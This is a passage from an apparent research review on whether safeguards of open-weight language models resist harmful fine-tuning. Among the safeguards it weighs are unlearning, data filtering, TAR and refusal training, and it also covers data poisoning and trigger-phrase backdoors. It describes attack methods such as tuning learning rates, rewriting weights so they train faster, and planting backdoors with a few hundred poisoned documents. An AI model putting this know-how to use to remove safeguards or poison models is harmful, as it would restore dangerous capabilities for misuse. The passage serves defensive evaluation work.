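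They extend this conclusion to any safeguard that works by lengthening training, but the proof covers only defences that raise curvature through the weight matrices. The extension also depends on their argument that a defender can't lengthen training much by increasing distance. That argument is convincing for refusal training but less so for data filtering, where an attacker who undid an increase in curvature would still have to teach the model the missing subject.

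### Removing information does not guarantee slow recovery

If curvature can't provide security, the natural alternative is to leave nothing in the model to recover. The October paper by Rosati and colleagues examines whether zero mutual information at release can ever guarantee that an attack will take many steps. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent.

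It can't, as a model with a single parameter shows. The input x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the right answer is x itself. The model outputs a × x, and the developer releases it with a = 0, so its output is always zero and carries no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, and the model then answers every input correctly. The curvature of this loss is 1, so the learning rate is the 1/L that the theory recommends.

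Recovery is this fast because the model receives x in a form it can use directly, so training only has to connect x to the output. The measure of information doesn't reflect how easy that is.

A second version of the example has two parameters and outputs a × b × x. The output is zero whether the model is released with a = 0 and b = 1 or with both at zero. The first release recovers in one step. In the second, the gradient is exactly zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights and the step count is infinite. This resistance is fragile, since a small random change to the weights would let training start. Neither release contains any information about the answer, and both perfectly satisfy the same unlearning objective.

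These examples are closest to unlearning. For data filtering, the relevant quantity is the mutual information between the final weights and the documents the developer left out. Complete filtering makes it zero if the choice of harmful documents was independent of everything else in training. Even then, the model can learn about the same subject from other documents. For example, a model trained without a particular collection of medical papers can still learn much of the underlying biology from textbooks. Rosati and colleagues show that their one-parameter model could also result from a completely filtered training run, so zero mutual information doesn't guarantee more than one step here either.

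Conversely, a model can keep all the information and still take longer to recover. In another of their constructions, a model is trained on one harmful example and many harmless ones, and only the order varies. Each harmless example that follows the harmful one shrinks its trace but never erases it. With a learning rate of 0.1 throughout and a recovery threshold of 0.1, the formula gives 7 steps if the harmful example came last and 8 if it came long before the end. The difference is small because only the starting loss has changed, as in the example where halving the gap saved 70 steps out of 299. In experiments on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, recovery also tended to be faster when the target data had come later in training.

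The general reason is that many different settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, the product ab is the same when a = b = 1 as when a = 0.001 and b = 1,000. These settings contain the same information about the subject but can train at very different speeds. If an attacker can convert one to another with little compute, a guarantee has to hold for the setting that trains fastest. An unlearned version of a small language model needed 280 steps to recover as released, but 25 after Rosati and colleagues rewrote its weights without changing its outputs. That was a single run on a very small model, though they also retested the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* this way.

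Their argument rules out only a guarantee based on information alone, and they say that filtering and unlearning may still be useful. Either could slow an attack by raising the initial loss, changing which representations the model can easily reach, or changing how the weights respond to training. Experiments are needed to determine whether either does so for a particular model.

The geometric bound assumes a minimum amount of progress per step, so it gives an upper limit on how long an attack takes. A guarantee of resistance needs a lower limit, so it would have to constrain the training dynamics by setting a maximum on progress per step. That maximum would have to hold along every path open to the attacker, even as training changes the model's features. Rosati and colleagues identify some of what this would require, such as limits on step size and control over how the model's response to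 updates changes during the attack, but they don't offer such a guarantee.

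## Experiments at one model size: how many steps each safeguard withstands

Theory doesn't predict how many fine-tuning steps a safeguard will withstand, so researchers have to measure it. Most of their tests use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which have a fair amount of specialised biology knowledge and are still cheap to fine-tune. Even at this one size, the counts for a single safeguard can differ more than twentyfold between tests, and any comparison between sizes has to account for that variation first.

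### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model. The training uses two nested loops. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model's current weights for 64 steps. The outer loop then adjusts the model to make such attacks less effective. They repeated this process 750 times for each weapons-related subject.

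The hard part is working out which change to θ would leave the attacker worse off. An exact answer would mean tracing the effect of every weight through all 64 steps of the attack, which takes a great deal of memory and computation. TAR instead treats Δ as a fixed displacement that would stay the same if θ moved slightly. The slope of the loss at θ + Δ can then stand in for the slope at θ, and the outer update is

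θ ← θ − η(λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂)

Here g₁ is the gradient of the tamper-resistance loss at θ + Δ, averaged over the simulated attacks, and g₂ is the gradient of a loss that keeps the model's predictions and internal representations on harmless text close to what they were. The learning rate is η, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two goals. The approximation ignores how changing θ would alter the attack's path, including its speed.

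Tamirisa and colleagues then ran 26 different attacks on the biology safeguard, most of them 500 steps long. Without any safeguard, the model scored 70.5% on the biology questions from *The WMDP Benchmark*. A version safeguarded with RMU scored 31% before the attacks and an average of 65% after them. The TAR version's score rose from 28% to an average of 35%. The TAR version also lost general knowledge, and its score on a broad exam fell from 67% to 55%.

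TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After five attacks, the ordinary refusal-trained model complied with an average of 72.5% of harmful requests, and the TAR version with 63.9%.

Tamirisa and colleagues concluded from these results that adversaries could not remove TAR safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". In an earlier version of the paper, they said thousands of steps. They did find weaknesses, mostly to attacks unlike those they had simulated in training.

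The average understates the importance of those weak spots, because resistance depends on the best attack. If 23 of the 26 attacks had left the model at 30% and the other three had brought it back to 70%, the average would still have been about 35%.

Qi and colleagues evaluated TAR independently in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and that the safeguarded model had lost fluency and unrelated abilities. Che and colleagues (2025) came to the same conclusions. O'Brien and colleagues call TAR expensive and delicate, and they cite both evaluations to explain why they left it out of their own tests.

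### Deep Ignorance: 10,000 steps on filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that had never learned the dangerous subject, so they had to find the relevant text among some 410 million web documents. They used a language model to extract 6,178 specialist terms from about 15,000 scientific papers close to the subject. In a test on labelled documents, flagging every document with at least two of these terms caught 98% of those on the subject, but more than half of the flagged documents were harmless.

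The milder version of the filter used a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, to keep some of the harmless documents that had been flagged. The classifier had to read only the flagged documents, so it used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

The models trained from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data all had 6.9 billion parameters, the same architecture and the same number of training tokens. By design, they differ only in their data, which makes the comparison cleaner than most.

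Measuring what the filtered models knew was hard because many of the exam questions can be answered without knowing biology. On the full set of 1,273 biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 52.8% and the strictly filtered one 39.9%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models could each answer the same 405 questions correctly from the options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered one 34.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues used these 868 questions to measure recovery, along with a version of the exam in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

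Each attack fine-tuned a model on scientific documents about the subject for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted attacks of up to this length, while the post-training safeguards they tested withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Those safeguards used circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a model so that its internal representations of harmful text point in directions unrelated to the original ones.

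Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text gave the clearest sign that the two kinds of safeguard work differently. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject did not change. This fits the view that circuit breaking hides knowledge the model still has, whereas filtered models never learned it and couldn't pick it up from harmless text.

The figure of 10,000 steps also reflects how long the test lasted. O'Brien and colleagues showed that S is above 10,000 for their own attack, but they didn't find its exact value. They say a faster attack probably exists. In the ten earlier papers they reviewed on similar safeguards, the longest attacks ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps.

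The room for recovery was also small. The filtered model scores only 8.5 percentage points below the unfiltered one on the 868 questions, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models soon after the unfiltered one passed 50% on the full exam. Other open models of about this size score between 56% and 65% on the same questions. Filtering a more capable model would leave a wider gap for an attacker to close, and it is hard to guess how that would change the step count.

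The benefit of filtering seems limited to knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked two chat models with 1.7 billion parameters, one trained on data from which other researchers had removed toxic and harmful text. That model was only slightly harder to fine-tune to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a tendency such as toxicity requires no precise facts, so a model can pick it up without having seen much of it. Accurate answers about a scientific subject depend on a small set of documents that a developer can remove.

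Filtering the data and also teaching the model false information about the subject was less successful. The false information slowed the attacks a little on multiple-choice questions, but it often made the safeguard worse on the other tests.

### Ten defences against one threshold

In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues attacked the released models from ten earlier defences in the same way. They counted an attack as successful when the model scored 60% on 255 biology questions kept out of the training data. Runs that had not reached that score stopped after 510 steps. They repeated each attack three times and tried up to five learning rates per model.

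The table gives the average number of steps at the learning rates that required the fewest and the most. The first row is Llama-3-8B-Instruct without an added safeguard, and the last is the strictly filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model from *Deep Ignorance*.

| Defence | What it does | Score before attack | Fewest steps | Most steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 51% | 16 | 93 |
| ELM | Makes the model predict text on the subject as a novice would | 20% | 20 | 120 |
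| RMU | Pushes representations of the subject towards a random vector | 26% | 23 | Over 510 |
| Circuit breaking | Turns representations of the subject away from the originals | 25% | 23 | 300 |
| RepNoise | Makes representations of the subject resemble noise | 33% | 30 | Over 510 |
| SimNPO | A simplified form of NPO | 34% | 30 | Over 510 |
| NPO | Treats text on the subject as a bad answer to avoid | 28% | 40 | Over 510 |
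| NPO-SAM | NPO, trained to hold up under small changes to the weights | 28% | 43 | Over 510 |
| GradDiff | Raises the loss on the subject and keeps it low elsewhere | 23% | 50 | Over 510 |
| TAR | Trains against simulated attacks | 29% | 66 | Over 510 |
| Filtering | Removes text on the subject before pretraining | 41% | 126 | Over 510 |

All nine post-training defences failed within 66 steps when the attack used a well-chosen learning rate. At the slowest learning rate, seven of them withstood 500 steps, so a laboratory that tested only that rate would have overestimated their resistance.

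Part of this spread arises because any model trains slowly at a very low learning rate. Comparing each defence with the unprotected model at the same learning rate removes some of the spread. At the four faster rates, attackers needed 1.3 to 1.5 times as many steps against RMU as against the unprotected model, and about three to five times as many against TAR. At the slowest rate, they needed at least 5.5 times as many against RMU. So RMU adds very little resistance against a competent attacker, and TAR adds somewhat more, but far too little to support a claim that it withstands hundreds of steps of attack from adversaries in general.

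The number of steps a safeguard withstands also depends partly on chance. At one learning rate, GradDiff lasted an average of 223 steps, but the standard deviation across the three repeats was 248, so a single run could have given a very different result. Rosati and colleagues shuffled the training data differently in each repeat because a defence can look strong under one particular order. They credit this improvement to Qi and colleagues.

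In a separate test of refusals, a safeguard counted as undone when a classifier judged more than 60% of the model's answers harmful. An ordinary refusal-trained Llama model lasted between 40 and 293 steps, depending on the learning rate. A version with RepNoise was undone after 63 steps at the fastest rate. At the slowest rate, only about 10% of its answers were harmful after nearly 2,600 steps, 41 times as many.

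Even the lowest step counts may overstate how long these defences last, because Rosati and colleagues found that optimisers that use the curvature of the loss undid the earlier defences very easily.

### Whether 126 steps contradicts 10,000

The filtered model's 126 steps seem to refute *Deep Ignorance*, where the same model withstood 10,000. The learning rate doesn't explain the difference, because O'Brien and colleagues used one between the two that Rosati and colleagues tried on this model. The optimiser probably doesn't either, since Rosati and colleagues used AdamW, the standard choice for fine-tuning language models.

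The training data, however, were different. O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on scientific documents and then tested it with an exam. Rosati and colleagues trained on questions from the exam itself and tested on others from the same set. Their 126 training steps covered about 750 questions, or at most a few hundred thousand tokens, compared with 305 million in the original test. That seems far too little text to teach a model a scientific subject that was missing from its earlier training.

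Practice could teach the model how to take the exam. The 60% threshold applies to a sample drawn from the full exam, which includes 405 questions that a model can answer from the options alone. The filtered model originally got about half of those 405 right. If practice taught it to get all of them right, its score on the full exam would rise by 16 points, from 40% to 56%, without it learning any new biology. To reach 60%, it would then need to get 41% of the other 868 questions right, which is less than the unfiltered model scored on them.

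This is only an upper limit on what exam technique could contribute. Testing the fine-tuned model on the 868 questions alone would show how much of the rise was real. In a related check, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered model on nearly 99,000 practice questions from a different exam, and its score on the 868 questions rose by only two points. General practice with multiple-choice questions therefore doesn't restore the missing knowledge, but practice on questions from the same exam could also teach the model that exam's giveaways and perhaps some of its facts.

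The thresholds aren't comparable either. O'Brien and colleagues measured recovery against the unfiltered model, which scored 52.8% on the full exam before any fine-tuning, so a fixed threshold of 60% requires the filtered model to exceed that baseline. Scores also depend on the scoring method. Tamirisa and colleagues measured Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 70.5% on the biology questions, while Rosati and colleagues measured the same model at 51%. With 255 questions, chance might account for a few points of that gap, but not for nearly 20. Some of the steps in the February test may only have taught the models to answer in the expected format.

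The two results are therefore compatible. Rosati and colleagues showed that a short attack can raise the filtered model's exam score, and O'Brien and colleagues showed that long training on text did not easily restore its knowledge. The second result seems more relevant to someone who wants real help with the subject. The first is still a reason for caution about exam scores, which may rise while the safeguard remains largely intact, or may be low only because the safeguard made the model worse at exams.

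The same attack is easier to interpret for the post-training defences. Their underlying models had already learned the subject, so a few dozen training steps could plausibly bring that knowledge back.

### The October retest

The February comparison left out an important control, the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues tested it alongside the strictly filtered one. They also rewrote both models' weights without changing the models' outputs, to check whether the filtered model's resistance came from the particular form of its weights. The rewriting made the filtered model train faster and the unfiltered one train more slowly. It takes a single pass over part of the weights and needs no data.

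All four versions then trained on about 1,170 exam questions for 293 updates. The table shows accuracy on these training questions and on 100 held-out questions, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Updates to reach 60% on practice questions (median) | Final score, practice questions | Final score, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
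| Filtered, rewritten to train faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to train more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

As released, the filtered model lagged behind the unfiltered one. After rewriting, it matched the unfiltered model on the practice questions. The slowed-down unfiltered model had seen all the biology text during pretraining, but it did worse than the released filtered model on the held-back questions and took longer to reach 60% on the practice questions.

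In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model" and suggest that filtering may have little or no effect once researchers account for this. Later in the paper, they limit their conclusion to these runs and this training budget.

The filtered model caught up fully only on the practice questions, where a model can do well partly by memorising. On the held-back questions, rewriting narrowed the gap from 14.7 points to 6. With only 100 questions, each score has a sampling error of about five points, and more runs on the same questions would not reduce it. The true remaining gap could therefore be anywhere from zero to most of the original.

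The comparison is also uneven, because Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one, which might have become faster too. An attacker would use the fastest version of either model, so a fair test would compare the fastest versions of both. Slowing down the unfiltered model shows that rewriting can create a gap as large as the one filtering seemed to produce, but it doesn't show that the original gap arose that way. The two models share an architecture and a training recipe, so there is no obvious reason for one to have ended up with much slower weights.

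Finally, this attack differed from the original. It lasted 293 updates instead of 10,000 and used exam questions instead of scientific documents. It also used plain gradient descent with small random batches, which is especially sensitive to how the weights are scaled. AdamW adjusts the update size for each weight separately, so the same rewriting could affect it differently. The choice of optimiser clearly matters. With AdamW in February, the released filtered model passed 60% on unseen questions after about 750 practice questions, but with plain gradient descent in October, it had reached only 45% after nearly 1,200.

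The retest shows that anyone claiming tamper resistance should check whether rewriting the weights, which takes little compute, speeds up the attack. A natural next experiment would be to rewrite both models to train as fast as possible, repeat the 10,000-step attack on each, and score them on the 868 questions without shortcuts.

### TamperTest: scoring the whole run

A single step count also hides what happens to the rest of the model. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed replace it with a score for the entire attack. At regular intervals they measure the model's safety, which is the share of the biology questions it gets wrong, and its capability, which is its average score on three general exams. They multiply the two and add up the results over the run:

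TRI = ∫₀ᵀ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

TRI stands for tamper resistance integral, t is the current step, and T is the length of the attack, which was 500 steps in the tests. The published values are all below 1, so they are evidently averages over the run. Because the formula multiplies safety by capability at each step, a model can't get a high score by being safe but useless, or by being safe at one step and capable at another.

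Suppose two models have a capability of 0.6 throughout a 500-step run, and their safety drops from 0.75 to 0.35 when the safeguard fails. If one safeguard fails at step 50 and the other at step 400, testing only at step 500 gives both models the same result. The product of safety and capability, averaged over the run, is 0.23 for the first model and 0.40 for the second.

Dahlgren and Muhamed applied this to three defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The version with latent adversarial training, which trains a model while disturbing its internal representations, scored 0.321. Circuit breaking scored 0.297 and TAR 0.145. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a close relative with no added defence, scored 0.316. Latent adversarial training's lead of 0.005 over the undefended model means very little, since each exam had only 100 questions.

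TAR came last of the eleven models tested because its capability collapsed. Its average safety was 0.917, the highest of the three defended versions, but its capability was only 0.144. Both numbers are odd. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets 75% of them wrong, so a safety of 0.917 means TAR did far worse than guessing. Most likely it often failed to give a usable answer. A plain step count would have made this look like strong resistance. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' findings and suggests that some of TAR's apparent strength comes from damage to the model.

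The integral also has drawbacks. It depends on where the run stops, so a safeguard that would fail at step 600 gets the same score as one that would last 10,000 steps. It also compresses differences. In the example above, one safeguard lasts eight times as long as the other but scores only 1.7 times as high.

The score is also less suited to comparing sizes. The eleven models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and Dahlgren and Muhamed saw no correlation between size and score. But eight had no added defence, so they still had any knowledge of the subject they had learned when the attack began. Larger models tend to know more biology, which lowers their safety, and to do better on general exams, which raises their capability. These two effects could cancel out in the score, regardless of how the number of steps needed to undo a safeguard changes with size.

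### What goes into a step count

These experiments suggest that a step count depends on the safeguard, the recovery threshold and how much effort the attacker put in. That effort includes choosing the data, optimiser and learning rate, and now also searching for a version of the weights that trains quickly. Some tampering needs no training, so a step count can't fully measure a model's resistance.

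Among the post-training defences in the February comparison, GradDiff and TAR lasted longest at three of the four faster learning rates, and the others usually failed within a few dozen steps. The evidence for lasting longer is strongest for filtering, which withstood far more training on relevant text, but how much longer it lasts is uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

The attacker's effort causes the most trouble for the step exponent because it can easily change with model size. Suppose a laboratory tunes its attack carefully on a 7-billion-parameter model and then, to save money, reuses the same settings on a 70-billion-parameter model. If those settings are five times slower than the best ones for the larger model, a safeguard whose true step count is the same at both sizes will appear to have a step exponent of 0.7. If the laboratory instead tuned on the larger model and the settings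 were five times too slow for the smaller one, the exponent would appear to be −0.7. Only a fresh search for the fastest attack at each size would reveal either error, since repeating the runs with different random seeds would not.

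## Released models of different sizes under the same fine-tuning

The cheapest way to study the effect of model size is to download models that come in many sizes and fine-tune them all in the same way. Studies that do this mostly test refusal training and other ordinary alignment, because those are the safeguards released chat models have.

### TamperBench

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) subjected each of 21 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to nine kinds of tampering. Six trained the model on harmful examples in some form, two trained it on harmless text, and one left the weights unchanged but disturbed the model's internal representations while it ran.

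Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of a model with one of the eight fine-tuning attacks, for a total of 6,720 runs. An automatic grader scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether it refused and how specific and convincing its answers were. For each pairing, they kept the trial with the highest score, provided the model had lost no more than 10% of its score on a general exam. Without that limit, the search could select a model that had lost much of its general ability. One model with 8 billion parameters fell from 59% to 18% on the exam, yet the grader still rated its answers as harmful.

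All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attack, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90. The table shows the average score across the malicious attacks by model size. Its scores come from a second grader that Hossain and colleagues ran as a check, which tends to give lower scores than the first.

| Models | 0.6–1 billion | 1.7 billion | 3–4 billion | 8 billion |
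|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, pretrained only | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3, post-trained | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, pretrained only | 0.57 | | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3, post-trained | 0.74 | | 0.78 | 0.76 |

In most rows the smallest model has a clearly lower score, and there is no steady trend above 3 billion parameters. With the first grader, the smallest pretrained Qwen3 model averaged 0.76 and the largest 0.84, mainly because the small model's answers were vaguer and less convincing. The two refused about equally often, 12% and 10% of the time, so the lower score is not good evidence that very small models resist tampering better.

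Hossain and colleagues also tried two larger models. Under one attack, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Qwen3-8B 0.81, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version 0.83. Under another, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Qwen3-8B 0.89. The larger models had 30 trials instead of 40 and trained on far fewer examples than the models in the main test, so their results may not be directly comparable. Still, the results show that size alone doesn't protect a 70-billion-parameter model. OpenAI found much the same with its open-weight model, gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), further training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while preserving general capabilities.

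Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Three used circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and TAR, which are described above. Another used CRL, which extends circuit breaking by also grouping the representations of harmful requests together. The last used ReFAT, which during training simulates attacks on the model's internal refusal signal. After the malicious attacks, the undefended model refused 10% of harmful requests, and every defended version except TAR refused between 9% and 13%. The TAR version refused 38%, and its worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88. As in the other tests, though, TAR had damaged the model. Before any attack, the TAR version scored 18% on the general exam, compared with about 45% for the undefended model, and a more lenient marking method raised its score only to 24%. All five versions have the same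 number of parameters, so comparing them can't show a trend with size.

### Why a worst-case score is not a step count

The search in TamperBench allowed runs of up to 1,024 steps and selected for the highest score rather than the shortest run. A safeguard that failed at step 20 and one that failed at step 600 could both score 0.88. The number of steps needed to break a safeguard could therefore rise or fall thirtyfold between the smallest and largest models without changing the scores. Where fine-tuning was the strongest attack, the results show that S was at most 1,024 steps at every size, so the step exponent could be positive, negative or zero.

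A smaller attack budget can reveal differences that a large one hides. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues limited the attack on Booster to 64 steps on mostly harmless data. Booster is a defence that trains a model so that a single step of harmful fine-tuning has little effect. After they tuned Booster against this weak attack, it cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82. Estimating a step exponent would require such tests at several budgets and model sizes, with the attack retuned each time.

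Even comparing released models of different sizes under the same fine-tuning might show little about refusal training, because the safeguard fails so fast. According to *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples can remove a model's refusals. After a hundred, six models from four families refused almost nothing, even with part of each model frozen to protect its refusals. The rate at which resistance scales with size also makes little practical difference here. Suppose the number of steps needed to remove the safeguard, S, is 30 for a model with 8 billion parameters and grows with model size to the power s. A model ten times larger would need nine or ten steps if s is −0.5 and about 95 if s is 0.5, and either attack takes very little compute.

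Model size has a clearer effect on what the attacker gains. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models before and after safeguard removal, and the dangerous capabilities that removal exposed grew with size.

### Data poisoning

Much of the older evidence that larger models are easier to alter comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker adds a few harmful examples to someone else's training data. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three models from one family, with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The poisoned examples taught the models to judge any text that mentioned a chosen phrase as positive, even when it was negative. With 100 such examples, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of these errors as the smallest one, and both larger models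 were wrong nearly every time. Larger models also needed fewer training iterations to reach the same error rate, which is direct evidence that the step exponent is negative for this task.

In the same study, however, poisoned examples meant to make a model give useless answers on any task lowered scores less for the largest model (25 points) than for the smallest (36.9 points).

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, thought three sizes from one family, with no error bars, too little to settle the matter. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful. One set weakened refusals, another taught a political bias, and a third taught the model to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. After each pass through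 the data, they measured how much the model's harmfulness score had risen and fitted

rise in score = α + β × log N

where α could differ between model series and between shares of harmful data. A positive β means that within a series, larger models picked up more of the harmful behaviour. For refusals, β was 0.063 after five passes, with a standard error of 0.020. If the logarithm is the natural one, a model ten times larger would gain about 0.15 more on a scale from 0 to 1. The political bias gave a β of 0.040, which reached statistical significance only in the last two passes. For insecure code it was 0.024, and chance could explain it.

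Google's Gemma 2 was the only series whose larger versions learned less of the harmful behaviour. Without Gemma 2, the trend for larger models to learn more was significant for all three behaviours in nearly every pass. However, leaving out the one exception after seeing the results makes any trend look stronger. Bowen and colleagues report the figures with and without Gemma 2. They suggest the exception might come from distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. Alternatively, the smallest Gemma 2 model might be unusually easy to poison.

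Bowen and colleagues conclude that larger models learn harmful behaviour more quickly. Their data fit that conclusion but don't establish it. They compared scores after the same amount of training, whereas a step exponent depends on how much training each model needs to reach the same score. The change in β is also a little odd if the larger models were only faster, because the smaller ones should eventually have started to catch up. For refusals, β was 0.037 after the first pass and 0.062 after the second, then barely moved. The updates shrank towards zero over the run, which may have stopped the smaller models from catching up. But the larger models may also have given better answers once they complied, as in TamperBench, which used the same scoring system.

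Another weakness is that Bowen and colleagues used the same training settings for all 24 models, so part of the trend could reflect which sizes those settings suited.

More recent results are mixed. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on 1,000 ordinary examples and ten poisoned ones, which were meant to make the models slip a chosen name, place, animal or year into their creative writing. They found no consistent relationship between model size and the attack's success, and concluded that the design of the poisoned examples mattered much more. But their figures look different when grouped by model family. The table shows how often the attack worked, averaged over 16 designs.

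| Family | Success rate, from smallest model to largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | 30% (3 billion), 37% (7 billion), 52% (14 billion), 48% (32 billion) |
| Qwen-3 | 34% (4 billion), 47% (8 billion) |
| Llama 3 | 42% (3 billion), 44% (8 billion) |
| Gemma 2 | 38% (2 billion), 36% (9 billion) |

The largest model is easier to poison than the smallest in three of the four families, with Gemma 2 again the exception. The pattern does not hold across families, because the six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters range from 26% to 47%, a spread almost as wide as the largest rise within any family. Four families are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result conflicts less with Bowen and colleagues than it first appears to. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested models that reason step by step and also found that poisoning succeeded more with larger models.

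### A near-constant number of examples

The studies so far kept the amount of harmless data the same at every model size. In pretraining, larger models see far more harmless data, which might dilute the poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish only after a trigger phrase.

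Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents were not enough to implant a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size they tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and their share of the data hardly mattered. The same was true in fine-tuning when the harmless data varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but those tests did not compare models of different sizes.

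They also noticed that the attack was less efficient per example when each training step included many poisoned examples. They tentatively suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, however many examples each update contains. If that number is the same at every model size, the step exponent for planting this backdoor is about zero.

Souly and colleagues see their result as consistent with a size effect. If harmless data weakens the poison even slightly, larger models must be learning more from each poisoned document, because the poison works on them despite being more diluted. That effect is probably small here, since Souly and colleagues found that halving or doubling the usual amount of harmless data made little difference for the models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters.

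Clean data can sometimes weaken the effect of poisoned data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studied fine-tuning in which a student model picks up a trait from examples written by a teacher model. In one experiment, the student showed the trait 70% of the time after training on 4,743 poisoned examples and 95,257 clean ones, but only 26% of the time after training on 150,000 of each. In another, adding clean examples to 500 poisoned ones weakened the effect. The near-constant count of poisoned examples may therefore hold for simple backdoors but not for every behaviour.

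None of these counts estimates S for a safeguard. Training in a backdoor means linking a phrase to a response the model would otherwise never give, while keeping its behaviour normal the rest of the time. Removing refusals requires much less, since the model can already produce the answers. A poisoner also controls only a few examples in someone else's dataset, while anyone with open weights can choose all of the training data. The refusal test by Bowen and colleagues falls between the two cases because it removed a safeguard, but with no more than 100 harmful examples among 5,000.

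### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that alignment is so easy to remove because language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to pull them back towards how they behaved after pretraining.

Their theory treats a model as a compressor. A model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits, so training on several datasets amounts to compressing them all with a limited number of parameters. When a small new dataset disturbs the arrangement, the model gives up most on the datasets that count least towards the total. Roughly,

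size of dataset × change in the model's fit to it

comes out the same for every dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, a disturbance changes the fit to the alignment data 10,000 times as much.

The formula depends on dataset sizes, not the number of parameters. Larger models usually have more pretraining data, which would indirectly make their alignment relatively weaker. The theorem describes a model trained on all the datasets together, while real alignment and fine-tuning happen one after the other.

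Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. Models that got more of the safe training started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended up lower. The researchers call this fall rebound. They also compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger the model, the faster its safety dropped at first and the more slowly it dropped afterwards. More pretraining had the same effect in TinyLlama, a small model they tested after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. A parallel test with positive and negative film reviews gave the same pattern.

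If a larger model's safety score falls faster at first but more slowly later, the step exponent could be positive or negative, depending on the recovery threshold. Suppose a small and a large model both start with a safety score of 90. After 100 unsafe examples, the small model scores 70 and the large one 60. After 1,000, they score 50 and 55. The large model fails first if the threshold is 65, but the small one fails first if it is 52.

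Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theory depends on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and that cost kept them from testing elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment. They also leave measuring how strongly elasticity grows with parameter count to future work. Three sizes from one family can suggest whether elasticity rises or falls with size, but are too few to estimate a scaling exponent.

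A later theory explains rebound without any reference to the amount of pretraining data. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, split the effect of each update into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's own current behaviour. In the simplest case, the rebound force at a given point in an answer is

−p × A + (1 − p) × B

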